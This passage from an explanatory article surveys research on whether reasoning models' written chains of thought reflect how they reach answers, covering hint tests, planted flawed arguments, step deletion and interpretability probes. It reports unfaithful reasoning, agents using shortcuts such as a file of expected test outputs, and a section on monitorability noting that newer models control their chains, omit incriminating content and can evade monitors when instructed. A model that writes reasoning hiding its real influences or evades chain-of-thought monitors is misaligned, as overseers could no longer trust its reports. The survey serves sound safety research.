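Some answers may match the user's views by chance. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's views only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on where and how the evidence appeared. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. But a model that ignored the evidence and picked a side at random would still match the user's views about half the time, and its written reasoning would have no influence to disclose.

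### Planting a faulty argument in the chain

*RFEval* covers 7,186 cases in seven areas, including mathematics, programming and law. For each case, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it.

To count as faithful, a model must be stance-consistent with and without the planted argument. It may change position if it identifies the step it is rejecting. The planted argument has causal influence if it changes the position taken in the model's own reasoning or in its answer.

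Suppose a model normally answers 12 minutes, and the planted argument gets 15 minutes by subtracting 2 litres a minute for the drain. The table applies the benchmark's formula to four possible responses.

| What the model writes after the planted argument | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the subtraction and concludes 15 | 15 | Faithful |
| Accepts the subtraction and concludes 15 | 12 | Unfaithful |
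| Points out that the drain is closed and works out 12 | 12 | Unfaithful |
| Starts again without comment and works out 12 | 12 | Unfaithful |

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful by this standard. Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the planted argument. Inconsistency was comparatively rare without it, so the figure does not mean that half of ordinary answers conflict with their reasoning. The gpt-oss models often departed from the planted argument as soon as their own reasoning began. Qwen models and distilled DeepSeek models more often failed later, between their own reasoning and the final explanation or answer. The later failures are worse for a reader, because a model that discards the planted argument may still base its answer on the reasoning it then writes.

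The formula also fails a model that openly corrects the planted error, because its reasoning and answer both stay at 12, even though a careful reader would consider this the best of the four responses. Such cases cannot explain most of the failures, since a lack of causal influence was less common than inconsistency, but they make the scores harder to interpret in subjects where models can easily spot a mistake. The average score was 24% in programming and 28% in mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions.

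*RFEval* also compares versions of two models from different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for OLMo-3-7B. The researchers suggest that RLVR-style rewards for formatting and right answers contribute to this decline. But a version of MiMo-7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning scored 58.7%, almost the same as the pretrained model. OLMo-3's training also includes a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, so preference training may have caused part of its decline.

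### Removing and replacing steps

Several experiments suggest that models can do without much of the reasoning they write. A 2025 paper by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps barely lowered performance. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without lowering performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.

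An unchanged answer doesn't show that a model ignored an edit to its reasoning, because the model may have repaired the damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), inserting random text or characters often lengthened the chain by more than 50%, not counting the insertion, as models recovered from the edit. Paraphrasing the chain shortened it by about 60% for most models and made their answers less robust. The researchers link this to a loss of expressions of doubt, without which models stop reasoning too soon. The wording of a chain can therefore affect the outcome even when its content stays roughly the same.

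Another approach is to measure how much each part of the chain improves the model's chance of success. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stopped a chain at various points and had the model finish it 128 times from each one. They call the share of right answers the potential of the chain so far. Value labels for process reward models estimate the same quantity.

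On problems from the 2024 AIME, potential rose more or less steadily in at most 45% of any model's successful chains. Many chains contained detours that lowered the chance of success, and much of the progress came in sudden jumps. In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's successful chains, potential stayed close to zero until very late, a pattern Bachmann and colleagues associate with lucky guesses. They found no such chains in Qwen3-32B.

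Text may be necessary even if it does not raise the potential (the model's chance of success). Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right when it writes out the working. Its chance of success is already high before it starts writing, so completing the working barely changes it, but deleting the working could make the answer wrong.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by corrupting one step, cutting off everything after it and making the model continue. Models tended to ignore the corrupted step on easy tasks and follow it on hard ones. The difference was clearest in Gemma and smaller in a distilled DeepSeek model, which corrected more of the errors. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a score for how much the reasoning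 affected the answer also varied, from about 0 on some tasks to 0.56 on some logic problems.

There is also evidence that models sometimes compute the answer while writing their reasoning. In the controlled arithmetic tasks of *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), models had not determined the answer when they finished reading the question. They worked out the intermediate results and the answer as they wrote the chain. By contrast, in the older addition test by Bao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 often wrote a faulty chain and then gave the right answer.

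### Whether the text means what it says

Kambhampati argues that a readable chain of thought need not describe the process that produced the answer. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the chain adds text that makes a suitable answer more likely, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. The words can help even if they do not mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Kambhampati accepts that these models solve difficult problems but disputes the usual explanation of how they do it.

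Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the collapse in accuracy Apple found on certain puzzles in 2025 came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also cites the OpenAI model that in 2026 solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and says that the model reasons as a human would.

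Bubeck's reply is strongest against claims that reasoning models cannot solve hard problems, because newer models can disprove those claims by solving such problems. But a correct solution does not show whether the written reasoning produced it. As with the Lean proofs, the solution would be just as valid if the model had found the key idea through a computation missing from its written reasoning.

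Outsiders cannot easily check whether the proof for the unit distance problem depended on the steps in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI released a summary of the model's chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of its Codex model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outside researchers cannot delete a step from the original and see whether the proof changes.

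Success on hard problems does make it unlikely that the model reaches its answer without using the chain. A model can do only a limited number of successive computations before it writes each token, so a long derivation has to pass some intermediate results through the text. Bachmann and colleagues also found that other models can use what a chain contains. The first 20% of a stronger model's chain was enough to help a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed, and GPT-OSS-20B's chains helped Qwen3-0.6B, a model from another family.

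One of their examples uses the identity

$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n^2 + 3n + 1)^2.$$

Anyone who reads this line can use it to simplify the problem, and apparently a weaker model can too. This is some evidence against the view that the words are only a private memory aid. Kambhampati could reply that models trained on similar text respond to similar prompts. The experiment also doesn't show that the stronger model used the line as a reader would.

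Hint tests have a different limitation, which is that the hint supplies the answer and leaves the model little need to work it out. A model that copies "12" from a note may still depend on every line of its written reasoning when it solves an olympiad problem without a note. Failures on hint tests show that written reasoning can omit an important influence when a shortcut is available. They are directly relevant to hard problems when an agent finds a shortcut, such as a file containing a test's expected output.

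Newer models may be harder to trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without a written chain, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its chain better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information, but the evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are also weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's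 tests.

### When an edit changes what it is meant to measure

Researchers who test a model by altering its chain of reasoning usually assume that the model otherwise works as it did before. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang and colleagues (2026) edited steps to see whether those that seemed essential to the argument had helped produce the answer. They found some unfaithful chains, but also cases where the edit itself changed how the steps affected one another and the answer. Earlier researchers had found that language models contain redundant information, as well as backup mechanisms that take over when someone disables the usual ones.

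Suppose a model takes the inflow from line 2 of its written reasoning when it calculates 120 ÷ 10. A researcher deletes line 2, but the model takes the inflow from the question instead and still answers 12. The researcher might wrongly conclude that line 2 had no effect on the original answer. Deleting the inflow from the question as well would not show which source the model originally used, because the model could not solve the problem without the inflow in either case.

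Probes like those of Hong and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not edit the chain. But detecting the inflow in the model's activations shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it to reach 12.
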